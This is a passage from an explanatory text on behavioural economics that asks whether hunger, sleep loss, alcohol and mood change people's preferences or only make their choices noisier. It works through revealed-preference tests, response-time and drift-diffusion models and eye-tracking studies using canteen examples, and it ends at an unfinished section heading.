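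In their own study, people slept as they wished at home for a week. Average sleep did not predict their choices, but people whose sleep efficiency varied more from night to night took more risks with losses. Noise is a less natural explanation here, because the average score for losses was already slightly risky, and random choice should have moved it towards zero. But this was the only significant result from testing four measures of sleep on both gains and losses, so it could be due to chance.

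A score near zero would be easier to interpret if the gambles had different average payoffs. Someone who no longer minded risk but still chose carefully would always take the gamble with the higher average payoff, while someone choosing at random would take it half the time.

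## Do hungry, sleepy or drunk people choose less consistently?

Economists can test whether hunger, sleepiness or alcohol makes people choose less precisely by checking whether they contradict themselves more often in that state. Someone who chooses by coin toss will sooner or later contradict herself, but someone who no longer minds risk can still follow a clear ranking. A change only in what people value should therefore not add contradictions.

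### A contradiction in two lunches

Suppose the woman at the canteen has 12 dollars to spend on soup and bread for herself and some colleagues. On Monday soup costs 2 dollars a bowl and bread 1 dollar a roll, and she buys 5 bowls and 2 rolls. On Tuesday soup costs 1 dollar and bread 2 dollars, and she buys 2 bowls and 5 rolls.

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's lunch for 9 dollars and had 3 dollars left for more food. So she must like Monday's lunch better, as long as more food is never worse. But on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's lunch for 9 dollars, so by the same reasoning she must like Tuesday's better. No single utility function fits both purchases.

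The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions. Suppose a person's choices show that she likes x at least as much as y, either because she chose x when she could have afforded y or through a chain of such choices. Under GARP, she must then never choose y when x would have cost less. *Ever since Allais* (2021) explains that if someone's choices from ordinary budgets obey this rule, a continuous utility function that rises with the amount of each good can account for all of them, and the economist does not need to know which function it is.

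Most people who make enough choices contradict themselves a little, so economists also measure how badly they do so. The usual measure is the Afriat index, named after the economist Sydney Afriat. To calculate it, economists suppose that the woman had only a fraction e of her 12-dollar budget each day. Tuesday's lunch then counts as something she turned down on Monday only if she could have bought it with 12e dollars. It cost 9 dollars, so once e drops below 0.75 she could not have afforded it and the contradiction disappears. Her index is therefore 0.75, while a perfectly consistent person scores 1. If one of the two rejected lunches had cost 11.40 dollars instead of 9, the woman's index would have been 0.95, because cutting her budget by 5 percent would have been enough to remove the contradiction.

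The index reflects how much money is at stake in a contradiction, not how often people contradict themselves. A tired person who becomes careless mainly when options are nearly tied may therefore score almost as well as before. Murphy and Banerjee point out that the index can equal 1 even when choices break the rule. This can happen when a rejected lunch costs exactly what the person spent, because the smallest cut in her budget then removes the contradiction. Such cases made up most of the violations in three of the four studies they reviewed.

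### How a random chooser can pass

If the woman had 30 dollars on Tuesday instead of 12, she could afford everything she could afford on Monday, and none of her choices could contradict each other. The test only works if the budgets cross, so that on each day she can buy something she couldn't afford on the other.

Even then, two budgets are far too few. Suppose she has 12 dollars on both days and spends it at random, with every split equally likely. Each day she has a 1 in 3 chance of picking a lunch that would be cheaper on the other day. She contradicts herself only if she does this on both days, so she passes eight times out of nine.

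With 50 budgets there are 1,225 pairs to compare, as well as longer chains, and a random chooser is very unlikely to be consistent across all of them. The placement of the budgets also matters. Hammond and Traub (2012) argue in *A Three-Stage Experimental Test of Revealed Preference* that a powerful test with two goods needs a budget line that passes through two bundles the person has already chosen from other budgets. They used this idea in an experiment with 41 students.

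### Drinkers in a bar

Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro (2013), in *An expected utility maximizer walks into a bar…*, compared bar customers' choices with their blood alcohol levels. People well above the legal limit for driving obeyed GARP about as often as sober people did. In a further experiment, men's attitude to risk did not vary with alcohol. Women were more cautious than men at low levels of alcohol, but the difference shrank at higher levels, and the estimates implied that it would vanish at nearly twice the legal limit.

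Lazzaro, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Menstrual Cycle Phase on Economic Choice and Rationality*, reused the food version of this test with 36 women at four points in the menstrual cycle. Each woman saw 11 sets of bundles containing cookies, milk or both, and picked one bundle from each set. One set might offer 12 ounces of milk, 6 ounces and a cookie, or two cookies. At the end she received one of the bundles she had picked. The average Afriat index was between 0.96 and 0.98 each time, although in a separate gambling task the women were less averse to losses around ovulation.

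The food test assumes that having more cookies or milk is never worse. Lazzaro and colleagues designed the bundles with this in mind, but the assumption is risky when comparing hungry and full people. Someone who has just eaten may sensibly prefer two cookies to six, and her choices could then violate GARP even though she made no mistake.

The bar experiment has a different weakness, because the customers decided how much to drink. If people who choose consistently also tend to drink more, this could hide a harmful effect of alcohol. A laboratory experiment, *Economic Behavior under the Influence of Alcohol* (2015), reduced this problem. It also found no change in men's attitude to risk, but some evidence that alcohol made women more cautious, the opposite of the result in the bar. The finding about consistency does not depend on which experiment is right about risk. Alcohol may still add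 some noise to choices, and *A model of decision making under alcohol intoxication*, by McMullin, McCarthy and Davis-Stober, includes a parameter for a noisier perception of what each option offers.

### Morning people at night

In *Sleepiness, Choice Consistency, and Risk Preferences*, a 2014 working paper that they published in 2017, Castillo, Dickinson and Petrie avoided the problem of people choosing their own state. They used an online survey to find people who are naturally most alert in the morning or in the evening, then randomly assigned each of them to a session at 7:30 in the morning or 10 at night and did not let them switch. In the published version, 115 people came at a good time of day for them and 87 at a bad time. The second group reported feeling sleepier.

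Each person divided tokens between two accounts 50 times, at prices that changed each round. The computer then picked one account, with equal chances, and only the tokens in that account paid out. Someone who wanted to avoid all risk could put the same number in each.

The two groups were about equally consistent. The Afriat index was above 0.9 for 78 percent of the people tested at a good time and 83 percent of those tested at a bad time, and 13 percent of each group had a perfect score of 1. Simulated random choosers scored much lower than either group.

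But the sleepier group took more risk. Castillo and colleagues used the choices to estimate the sure payment that each person would value as much as a given gamble. Relative to the gamble's average payoff, this payment was 4.4 percentage points higher in the sleepier group. Among only the most consistent people, the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. The sleepier group also put more of their tokens into the cheaper account when the prices were far apart. Random choice is an unlikely explanation, because it would have made them respond less to prices.

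Castillo and colleagues conclude that sleepiness changed people's preferences but not their rationality. The experiment is better evidence of a change in preferences than a count of safe choices would be, because a longer or shorter list would not produce the same pattern. However, being awake at the wrong time of day makes people only mildly sleepy, and a night without sleep might affect consistency more.

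### With and without breakfast

The closest experiment on hunger is reported in *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger* (Shabat-Simon, Shuster and colleagues, 2018). Students visited the laboratory twice, a week apart, fasting for 12 hours before each visit. On one visit they ate one or two sandwiches before the tasks, and on the other they ate nothing. Each time they made 50 choices for money, like those in the sleepiness experiment.

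Shabat-Simon and colleagues tested 46 people and found no significant effect of hunger on any of three measures of consistency. On one measure, where zero means no contradictions, the average was 0.05 when people were fasting and 0.07 when they had eaten. This is weak evidence that hunger makes no difference, because people varied enough that the true effect of fasting could plausibly range from removing nearly all of the inconsistency to increasing it by almost half. Shabat-Simon and colleagues also point out that people were so consistent in both sessions that they had little room to improve, and that Yamada's hungry marmosets did become more consistent.

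They had also left out three people whose choices in a separate lottery task were too random to analyse. This is common practice, but it can hide the effect when the question is whether a state makes people choose at random. If the three chose randomly whether or not they had eaten, leaving them out hardly affects the comparison. But suppose they scored 0.50 on the same measure when fasting and 0.07 after breakfast. Including them would raise the fasting average from 0.05 to 0.08, and hungry people would then seem less consistent than fed ones rather than more.

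The lottery task offered a choice between 10 shekels for certain and a chance of winning up to 95. People took the lottery more often when its expected value, or average payoff, was higher. Shabat-Simon and colleagues also measured amylase, an enzyme in saliva that increases after a meal, and treated a small increase during the session as a sign of greater hunger. In the fasting session, each extra shekel of expected value raised the log-odds of taking the lottery by 0.12 for the average person. The increase was 0.17 for people whose amylase reading was two standard deviations below average and 0.07 for those two standard deviations above.

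Shabat-Simon and colleagues interpret this as hunger making people bolder. That could be right, because a less cautious person's choices follow expected value more closely, but greater precision or a greater desire for money would also make choices follow expected value more steeply. Comparing hungry and sated people on the expected value at which they take the lottery half the time would help separate boldness from precision. Greater boldness would lower that value, but greater precision would not, as with the price of a ladle of soup.

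It is also doubtful that the saliva readings measured hunger. Amylase rose on average during the fasting session, although nobody ate, and Shabat-Simon and colleagues attribute the rise to the enzyme's daily rhythm. The readings were also almost unrelated to how hungry people said they were. The experiment did control whether people ate breakfast, but this made no significant difference to their lottery choices. They took the lottery for money 32 percent of the time when fasting and 31 percent after eating.

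### Consistent mistakes

Even if sleepiness has left the woman as consistent as before, she could still be making mistakes, as long as they are always in the same direction. If she judges each option by u + b, where b is again her bias, then u + b is a utility function, and her choices will obey GARP as long as more still seems better to her. Her consistency shows that she is maximising some utility function, which may differ from what she wants.

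In the token task, for example, suppose a participant can put 20 tokens in account X and 40 in account Y, or 60 in X and 20 in Y. Since the accounts are equally likely to pay out, the first option gives her an even chance of 20 or 40 tokens, and the second an even chance of 20 or 60. Nobody who understands the task and wants money should choose the first option. But someone convinced that Y is her lucky account might choose it every time and never break GARP.

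Castillo and colleagues found that people made such choices, putting more tokens in the more expensive account, about a third of the time. The sleepier group did so no more often than the others. The groups also did not differ on stricter tests, such as whether the choices fit a utility function that treats both accounts alike, or one that values each gamble by its expected utility.

But some mistakes would pass all of them. Suppose a sleepy person underestimates how much she will mind going home with 5 dollars instead of 15. She will choose exactly like someone who really does mind less, so she will seem to have a stable and slightly greater taste for risk.

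### Tasks with a right answer

Researchers can avoid this problem by setting tasks whose right answer doesn't depend on taste. Dickinson and Drummond (2008), in *The effects of total sleep deprivation on bayesian updating*, used two bingo cages. Cage A held four green balls and two red ones, and cage B held three of each. The experimenter rolled a die to choose a cage, then drew a ball from it six times, putting the ball back after each draw. Participants had to say which cage it was. They knew how likely the die was to select each cage and saw each ball drawn, but they didn't see the roll. They earned $12 for a right answer and $2 for a wrong one.

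A good answer combines the chances set by the die with the evidence from the balls. Suppose the die gives cage A a 1 in 3 chance, and four of the six balls are green. That result is about 1.4 times as likely with cage A as with cage B, so the odds on A rise from 0.5 to about 0.7, which is a probability of 41 percent. B is still the better answer, but someone who pays too much attention to the balls will say A.

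The 24 participants did six rounds when rested and six after 22 to 25 hours awake. They named the right cage 68.1 percent of the time when rested and 67.4 percent after losing sleep. Each figure comes from only 144 answers, so the study could have missed a real drop of as much as 11 points.

Losing a night's sleep hardly changed people's accuracy, but it seemed to change how they reached their answers. Dickinson and Drummond estimated how much weight people gave to the balls and to the die, which should count equally. Rested people gave the balls a weight of 2.41 and the die 1.53, so they relied too much on the balls. After a night without sleep, the weights were 0.98 and 0.94. When four balls were green and the die favoured B, as in the example, rested people wrongly chose A in 9 of 17 cases, and sleep-deprived people did so in 3 of 14. Another 12 people who were rested both times did not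 show the same drop in the weight on the balls, so practice is unlikely to explain it.

The scale confound applies here too, so the apparent removal of a bias by sleep loss may only reflect more noise, which would reduce both weights by the same proportion. The weight on the balls fell by an estimated 59 percent and the weight on the die by 39 percent, but the second estimate is so uncertain that a common fall of about 55 percent would be compatible with both. Dickinson and Drummond themselves suggest that sleep-deprived people may have given less weight to everything. Sleep loss may also have both improved the balance between the weights and added noise. The first should have made people more accurate and the second less accurate, so the two effects could have cancelled out.

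A task like this tests only one part of a decision. Canteen staff could ask the woman which of two soups is saltier, and her answer would show whether she still knows this when she is hungry, but not whether she takes saltiness into account when she orders.

### Contradictions without mistakes

People can also contradict themselves without choosing badly. Before dinner, a guest may prefer lamb to ice cream. After eating the lamb, she may prefer ice cream to coffee, and a little later she may prefer coffee to more lamb. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) use this example in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* and show that similar changes in state can mislead researchers who study animals.

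They let starlings choose between a large meal after a long delay and a small meal after a short one. They also trained the birds with a third, worse option, known as a decoy. Other researchers had found that a decoy can change which of the two better options an animal prefers, and had taken this as a sign of irrationality. But animals have to learn about each option by trying it, and one decoy may leave them better fed than another.

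Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested birds with two decoys, one of which supplied more food. In one group of six, the preference for the large meal tended to be stronger with the leaner decoy, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In another group of six, the researchers gave extra food to make up the difference and found no such effect. The preference shifted again when they varied how well fed the birds were without using a decoy. The birds' choices broke the usual rules of consistency only when the researchers compared a better-fed condition with a leaner one, never within a single condition. With so few birds, the study could have missed small effects of the decoys themselves, but the pattern fits a change of state well.

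It is less clear what hunger changed. The birds preferred the large meal in both conditions, and having less food made that preference stronger. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that picking the worse meal harms a bird more when food is short. They also suggest that well-fed birds may pay less attention to their options, which would be a change in precision.

The same thing can happen to people during an experiment. Participants in Shabat-Simon and colleagues' study reported becoming hungrier during the 75-minute fasting session. If hunger changed their taste for risk, their early choices could contradict their late ones even if each choice matched what they wanted at the time. Researchers can check for this by testing whether choices made at opposite ends of the session contradict each other more often than choices made a few minutes apart.

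### Pooling the choices from two states

This suggests testing GARP on hungry and full choices separately, then on both together. Suppose the woman was hungry on Monday, when she bought 5 bowls of soup and 2 rolls, and full on Tuesday, when she bought 2 bowls and 5 rolls. An economist records many more of her lunches and finds contradictions only when pooling the hungry and full ones. Her choices fit one ranking when she is hungry and another when she is full. Noise cannot easily explain this, because it would also have produced contradictions within the hungry lunches or within the full ones.

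*FOR LOVE OR REWARD?* applies this method to giving money to parents and to strangers. It measures contradictions by how much money a trader could make from them. In the canteen example, the trader could buy each lunch for 9 dollars on the day it was cheap and sell it to the woman for 12 on the day she chose it, making 6 dollars in all. For most participants, such losses were small when gifts to parents and gifts to strangers were analysed separately, and much larger when they were pooled. People seem to have followed one clear ranking when giving to parents and a different one when giving to strangers.

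The pooled test can still miss a change in taste. If the woman buys different things when hungry and when full, with the same budget and prices, her two choices do not break GARP, because she might like both equally. To detect the change, the economist has to raise the price of food on her hungry days and see whether she still buys more of it than when she is full.

Even then, the contradiction may be slight. In the earlier example, hunger doubles the weight she puts on food. Suppose that on a full day, food and other things each cost a dollar a unit, and she spends 12 dollars on 6 units of each. On a hungry day, food costs 1.50 dollars, and she spends 15.30 dollars on 6.8 units of food and 5.1 of other things. On each day she could have bought the other day's basket for less than she spent, for 11.90 dollars on the full day and 15 dollars on the hungry day. So she contradicts herself, but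 her Afriat index is 0.99. No other prices or budgets would bring the index for two such choices below 0.98, so an economist who counts anything above 0.95 as consistent would miss the doubling of her taste for food.

Pooling also tends to lower the index because a larger set of choices offers more chances for a contradiction, even if tastes stay the same. A fair comparison needs sets of the same size, such as 25 hungry and 25 full choices against 50 choices from a single state. Shabat-Simon and colleagues' experiment is well suited to this because the same people made 50 choices fasting and 50 after breakfast. The published analysis compares how consistent they were in each session. Castillo and colleagues tested each person at only one time of day, so they could not pool one person's alert and sleepy choices.

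If the woman's choices when hungry were consistent with each other, and so were her choices when full, but the two sets were inconsistent when combined, hunger might have changed her ranking. It might also have biased her the same way each time, for example by making her forget about the salt.

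## What do response times and eye movements add?

An economist could also time the woman at the counter and record where she looks. If hunger makes her forget the salt, she may stop looking at the label. If soup has become worth more to her, she may order it faster. Both measures help, but hunger and tiredness can also change speed and gaze directly.

### Easy choices are fast

People decide faster when one option is clearly better. They are quicker to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are far apart, and quicker to choose between two colours when they like one much more. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, note that choices between options of similar value are slower and harder to predict. Choices are also slower and harder to predict when people are unsure what the options are worth to them.

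In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this regularity to deal with lopsided noise, which can make a person usually take the dish she values less. Suppose the woman takes soup with probability p, which is above one half. Let F_soup(t) be the share of her soup choices that take her t seconds or less, and F_salad(t) the same share of her salad choices. They prove that soup is worth at least as much to her as salad if, at every time t,

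F_salad(t) ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × F_soup(t).

The condition is easier to check with counts. For any time limit, the diner must have made at least as many soup choices as salad choices within it. The table shows two invented sets of 100 lunches, both with 70 soups and 30 salads.

| Time limit | First set: soups | First set: salads | Second set: soups | Second set: salads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 15 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
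| 4 seconds | 40 | 18 | 35 | 24 |
| 8 seconds | 60 | 26 | 60 | 29 |
| None | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |

The first set passes at every time limit shown, even though her salad choices are slightly quicker on average. The second fails at 2 seconds. Half of the salad choices but only a seventh of the soup choices are made within that time, and a seventh times 0.7/0.3 is a third, which is less than the required half.

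The proof treats her speed as a measure of how far apart the dishes seem to her on the day. If a larger gap always means a faster choice, then the choices she makes within 2 seconds are the ones where the gap seems larger than some fixed size. Passing the test at every time limit therefore means that, for any size v, soup seems ahead by more than v at least as often as salad does. Her average judgement is

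average lead of soup = ∫ [P(soup ahead by more than v) − P(salad ahead by more than v)] dv,

where the integral runs over all sizes v above zero. If the bracket is never negative, the average can't be negative either. And if her errors average zero, this average is the true difference in utility. The economist doesn't need to know how long a gap of a given size takes her to judge, only that bigger gaps take less time.

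The test can fail to confirm that she prefers the dish she usually chooses, but it can never show that she prefers the other one. In the earlier example of lopsided noise, she valued salad more, but soup seemed half a point better to her on four days out of five, and salad seemed 7 points better on the fifth. She would therefore choose soup slowly and salad quickly, and soup would fail the test. Salad would fail too, because she chooses it on only 20 percent of days.

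This helps in comparing states. In that example, halving her errors switched her usual choice from soup to salad, and an economist who looked only at frequencies might report that hunger had reversed her ranking. An economist who also looked at response times would find no evidence that she ever preferred soup. If soup passed the response-time test on full days and salad passed it on hungry days, lopsided noise would no longer explain the reversal.

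Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the better dish always passes the test if the noise is symmetric, as it is under the logit rule. This remains true if something unrelated to the dishes, such as an inaccurate stopwatch, adds noise to the measured response times.

But the proof assumes that errors average zero. If hunger makes her overlook the salt at every lunch, soup will seem better to her than it is, so she will choose it quickly and the choice will pass the test.

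### Comparing speed on hungry and full days

Response times also indicate how large a utility gap is. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that, if the noise is symmetric, an economist can compare the gaps for two pairs of dishes. For each pair, the economist finds the time by which a share (1 − p)/p of the choices of the favourite are complete, where p is how often the woman chooses the favourite. A longer time means a smaller gap. Suppose she chooses soup over salad 70 percent of the time, so the share is 43 percent, and she makes 43 percent of those soup choices within 3 seconds. She chooses soup over rice 60 percent of the time, so the share is 67 percent, and she takes 5 seconds to reach it. Soup's lead over rice is therefore smaller than its lead over salad, so she must prefer rice to salad, even if nobody has ever offered her that choice.

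Response times might seem to remove the scale confound if used in the same way to compare a hungry day with a full one. In the first canteen example, hunger either raised soup's lead from 1 point to 3 or cut her errors, of up to 5 points either way, to a third of their size. When she is full, the gap she perceives averages 2.6 points, ignoring which dish is ahead. If soup's lead grew, the average rises to 3.4 points when she is hungry, so she should choose faster. If her errors shrank, it falls to 1.1 points, so she should choose more slowly.

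These opposite predictions hold only if she takes equally long to judge a gap of a given size in both states. If hunger made her so impatient that she judged a 1-point gap as quickly as she judges a 3-point gap when full, the two explanations would predict the same choices and response times. Tiredness could cause the same problem by slowing her down whatever she is choosing between.

To extend their results from one person to a population, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues have to assume that differences in response speed between people are unrelated to their tastes. They liken this to assuming that units of utility are comparable between people. Comparing one woman when hungry and when full requires much the same assumption.

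### Drift, threshold and starting point

Psychologists often use a more detailed account of the decision, the drift-diffusion model, to separate a change in speed from a change in accuracy. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them strongly enough. The drift is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the better option. The threshold is how much evidence she needs before choosing, so it measures her caution. The starting point shows whether she leans towards one option before she considers either. The non-decision time is the time taken by everything else, such as seeing the dishes and saying the order.

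Behaviour depends only on the size of the drift and threshold relative to the noise, so researchers usually fix the noise at 1. If she starts without a lean, the log-odds of choosing the better option are then

2 × drift × threshold,

and her average decision time is

(threshold/drift) × tanh(drift × threshold),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. In the earlier example of a bad night's sleep, the woman's rate of choosing soup fell from 88 to 73 percent. Either a lower drift or a lower threshold could cause that fall, but they have very different effects on her speed.

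| | Drift | Threshold | Takes soup | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a good night | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 seconds |
| After a bad night, lower drift | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 seconds |
| After a bad night, lower threshold | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 seconds |

If she has become much faster, she is probably choosing hastily. If she has become a little slower, her drift has probably fallen, but the model doesn't show why. The drift is the utility gap multiplied by the rate at which she turns that gap into evidence. Soup's utility lead over salad may have halved, or she may be turning the same lead into evidence half as fast. Response times therefore separate haste from the other explanations, but they don't resolve the scale confound within the drift.

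Tasks with a right answer avoid this problem. Suppose a sleepy person has to say which of two plates holds more beans and earns money for each correct answer. The plates differ by the same number of beans however she has slept, so a lower drift means she is taking in the evidence less efficiently. If her drift halved for both beans and soup, a loss of precision would be the natural explanation. If it fell only for soup, a change in taste would be more plausible, although sleepiness might also affect how well she imagines flavours but not how well she sees beans.

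A bias in the starting point affects quick choices most, because evidence has less time to outweigh it. Researchers use this to distinguish it from a bias in the drift, which acts throughout the decision. In *Catecholamines reduce choice history biases in perceptual decision making*, for example, the drug atomoxetine reduced the effect of people's previous choices on their drift, but not on their starting point.

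Such a lean can also make the test based on response times give the wrong answer. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the drift is 0.1 in favour of salad, but out of habit the woman starts 0.3 of the way towards soup. She will choose soup 60 percent of the time, and soup will be ahead at every time limit. Soup therefore passes the test even though the evidence favours salad. Her slowest choices are a better guide, because about 55 percent of them are for salad.

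### Hungry people choosing food

March and Gluth (2025), in *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice*, combined response times with eye movements to study hunger. They had 70 people fast overnight and come to the laboratory twice, five to ten days apart. Participants drank a protein shake that supplied a quarter of their daily calorie needs on one visit and had nothing on the other.

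On each visit, the participants rated 66 foods for taste and healthiness. They then made 190 choices between two foods while a camera tracked their eyes. The screen showed a picture of each food and its Nutri-Score, a nutritional grade from A to E. At the end, participants received a food they had chosen.

Participants chose the tastier food over the healthier one more often when hungry. For a typical participant, the estimated rate rose from about 63 to 67 percent. Hunger had no clear effect on how long they took to choose.

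To explain the choices, March and Gluth fitted a drift-diffusion model in which the drift depends on where a person is looking. Suppose one food is chocolate, which she rates T points tastier, and the other is an apple, which she rates H points healthier. Leaving aside a further discount on whichever food she isn't looking at, the drift towards the chocolate is proportional to

ωT − (1 − ω)φH

while she looks at the pictures. Here ω is the weight she gives taste, and φ is the share of the health information that she still counts when she isn't looking at it. While she looks at the Nutri-Scores, she counts health in full and discounts taste instead.

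Hunger raised the estimated weight on taste, which was between 0.70 and 0.83 after people drank the shake and between 0.79 and 0.92 when they were hungry. It lowered the share of unattended health information that they counted, which was between 0.43 and 1.12 after the shake and between −0.35 and 0.61 when they were hungry.

An example with values near the middle of these ranges shows how much each change matters. Suppose the chocolate is 1 point tastier and the apple is 5 points healthier. After the shake, with ω at 0.76 and φ at 0.8, the drift while she looks at the pictures is −0.20, which favours the apple. If hunger raised only ω, the weight on taste, to 0.86, the drift would be 0.30 in favour of the chocolate. If φ also fell to 0.1, the drift would be 0.79. With the same ω and φ, the drift while she looks at the Nutri-Scores would favour the apple, at −0.27 if she counts half the difference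 in taste.

A change in precision cannot easily explain the change in weights, because it would not alter the rate at which a person trades taste for health. In the example, a point of taste is worth about 3 points of health after the shake and about 6 when she is hungry. March and Gluth also estimated precision separately, as a number that multiplies the whole drift, and found no clear effect of hunger on it. If anything, people were slightly less precise when hungry. They also found no clear change in the threshold, which counts against haste as an explanation, and no sign that people leaned towards the tastier food before they started to compare.

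The evidence from gaze alone is weaker. Participants looked mostly at the pictures in both sessions. When hungry, they spent slightly more of their time on the pictures and about one percentage point more of it on the tastier food. March and Gluth estimate that this shift in gaze accounts for 0.08 of hunger's total effect of 0.27 on the log-odds of a tasty choice. The remaining 0.19 was no longer statistically significant, but it was most of the effect, so these results don't show that hunger works entirely through where people look.

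Gaze may also follow a preference instead of causing it, since people tend to look at what they are about to choose. There is some evidence that it can do both. In *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, the researchers timed a prompt according to where participants were looking as they chose between safe and risky options. The timing shifted choices towards the option the researchers had targeted, especially when participants were close to indifferent.

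### Forgetting about health or wanting calories

March and Gluth suggest that hunger may reduce a person's "ability or willingness" to keep health in mind while she looks at tasty food. If she is unable to, she makes the kind of error that models of inattention describe, but if she is unwilling, her goal has changed.

Hungry people's higher weight on taste fits a changed goal well, but their neglect of health information looks more like an error because it depends on where they look. Someone who had stopped caring about health should ignore the Nutri-Score even while looking at it, but the estimates imply that hungry people still took it into account when they looked at it.

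But perhaps a hungry person looks at the Nutri-Scores mainly on the few occasions when she cares about health. Her goal would then determine where she looks, and researchers using the model would mistake a goal that comes and goes for forgetfulness. They could test this by drawing people's eyes to the scores on randomly chosen trials. If hungry people had only forgotten about health, looking at the scores should make them consider it again when they choose. Telling people to think about health would be a poorer test. It does make them choose healthier food, but they may be adopting the goal that the experimenter suggested.

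The paper's referees suggested that hungry people may also want calories. Choosing energy-rich food after a long fast could be a sensible response to the body's needs. March and Gluth replied that hunger increased choices of high-calorie food even more than choices of tasty food. Participants also tended to rate high-calorie foods as less healthy, with a correlation of −0.73 between calories and health ratings. A person who wants calories will therefore seem to care less about health, even if she hasn't forgotten anything.

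The main model cannot detect this because it does not allow a negative weight on health. When March and Gluth removed that restriction, the weight became slightly negative for some people while they were hungry, as if a worse health score made a food more attractive. This would be hard to explain by forgetting, but the researchers had trouble getting stable estimates from that version of the model.

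Participants also knew which session was which, so some of the effect may come from what they expected hunger to do. March and Gluth mention an experiment in which people wanted food less after drinking water that they expected to reduce hunger.

### The same people choosing book coupons and donations

The participants made two other sets of 190 choices on each visit. In one set, they chose between a smaller book coupon soon and a larger one up to six months later. In the other, they divided money between themselves and a charity they had picked. *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice* (March, Ting and colleagues, 2026) compares all three tasks.

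Hunger did not significantly change how often people took the earlier coupon or the more selfish division. It also did not significantly change the weights they put on delay or on their own money, or how much they neglected information they weren't looking at. If hunger made people generally careless or inattentive, the effect should have appeared in these tasks too. The results therefore favour an effect specific to food, whether through taste or attention.

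The choices alone are weaker evidence for this than the model. Hunger changed the log-odds of taking the tempting option by 0.20 in the food task (standard error 0.10) and by 0.19 in the coupon task (standard error 0.14). The two estimates are almost the same size, but only the first is statistically significant. People whose food choices became tastier with hunger also tended to choose less patiently.

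In the coupon task, hunger also weakened people's initial lean towards the later, larger coupon, before they began to compare the two. This change in starting point may reflect a habit of waiting that hunger weakens. When hungry, people also sped up more in response to larger differences between the coupons, both in amount and in delay. Greater precision could explain this, but so could caring more about both money and time.

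March and colleagues acknowledge that book coupons and donations may not have tempted people enough to reveal an effect, and that a carbohydrate-rich shake might have given different results from a protein-rich one. The tasks also looked different. Grey squares represented money and delay, while the foods appeared as pictures, which hungry people may find harder to look away from.

### Mood near the point of indifference

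Emotions can shift choices in ways that noise does not explain well. Heerema and Pessiglione (2025), in *How mood-related physiological states bias economic decisions*, had 94 people read short stories, most with matching music, to make them feel happy or sad. After each story, participants chose between a small reward and a larger one that involved a delay, a risk or physical effort. The researchers had already found the point at which each person was indifferent between such options. Near that point, more or less symmetric noise leaves both options equally likely, so a steady shift towards one must come from something else.

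In *Mood fluctuations shift cost–benefit tradeoffs in economic decisions*, Heerema, Carrillo and colleagues (2023) found a moderate shift in choices with mood. They also tried anger and fear in the first 35 participants, but neither affected choices. They describe the effect of mood as a bias added to a person's usual valuation. They propose that this bias could have been useful in natural environments, where a good mood may be a sign that effort and risk are being rewarded. In the laboratory, the mood comes from a story unrelated to the rewards.

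That makes it reasonable to suspect a mistake, but the choices do not prove one. A cheerful person may really mind effort less while she is cheerful, whatever caused her good mood. It is harder to argue that her mood really changes the value to her of a reward that will arrive in a year, after the mood has passed.

Asking participants whether their emotions had influenced their choices did not help identify who had been affected. About three quarters of those who gave a clear answer thought they had been influenced. Heerema and Pessiglione estimated an average effect of 0.12 for these people and 0.13 for those who thought they had not.

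### Can confidence show how well someone chose?

Researchers sometimes ask people how sure they are that they picked the better option. Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Measuring Choice Difficulty* that lower confidence need not mean worse choices, even if people judge their own reliability perfectly. Someone who is less confident when tired may therefore not be choosing less well. The paper compares confidence, the randomness of choice, and the utility a person can expect from choosing with the information she has. Knowing how two of these change is generally not enough to tell how the third changes.

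Confidence concerns only which option is better, while utility also depends on how much better it is. Suppose a woman chooses between two canteen dishes each day. On nine days out of ten, one dish is better by 1 point. On the tenth, one is better by 20 because the other would make her ill. When rested, she picks the better dish on 70 percent of ordinary days and always avoids the one that would make her ill. When tired, she picks the better dish on 90 percent of ordinary days but can only guess on days when one dish would make her ill. If her confidence matches her accuracy, it averages 73 percent when rested and 86 percent when tired. Yet she loses more when tired, an average of 1.09 points per lunch compared with 0.27 when rested.

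Chambers and colleagues also identify conditions under which confidence is a good guide to how well people are doing. One is that every right answer earns the same amount, as in the task with beans. Sleepy people's confidence can therefore be informative in such a task, but it may be misleading when they choose lunch.

Confidence also does little to resolve the scale confound. If the woman picks the better dish on 80 percent of hungry days and knows it, she will be 80 percent confident on average, whether she now values soup more or chooses more precisely.

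It is better to ask her how much she would have to receive to swap the dish she has just picked for the other one. Chambers and colleagues show that this amount, measured in utility, tracks how well she is choosing. Suppose one dish is always better by a fixed amount, but which dish is better varies from day to day. If hunger has widened the gap from 1 point to 3 and she is right 80 percent of the time, her pick is better by 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 points on average, and she should ask for that much to swap. If the gap is still 1 point and she is right just as often because hunger has made her more precise, she should ask for only 0.6. As with Ke's choices between menus, this works only if she knows how reliable she is and the payment keeps its value when she is hungry.

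## What do choices made in one state for another reveal?

When the woman orders at the canteen counter, she is in the same state as when she eats a few minutes later. If she orders in advance, she may be full when she orders and hungry when she eats, or the other way round. An economist can then vary her decision state (the one she orders in) independently of her consumption state (the one she eats in).

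If someone orders more soup for days when she expects to be hungry than for days when she expects to be full, soup may really be worth more to her when she is hungry. But if being hungry on Monday changes her order for Tuesday, the reason is unlikely to be how much she will like the soup, because Tuesday's soup will taste the same however hungry she was when she ordered it. She may reasonably be using Monday's hunger to predict how hungry she will be on Tuesday, so the test works best when people already know what state to expect.

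### Snacks ordered a week ahead

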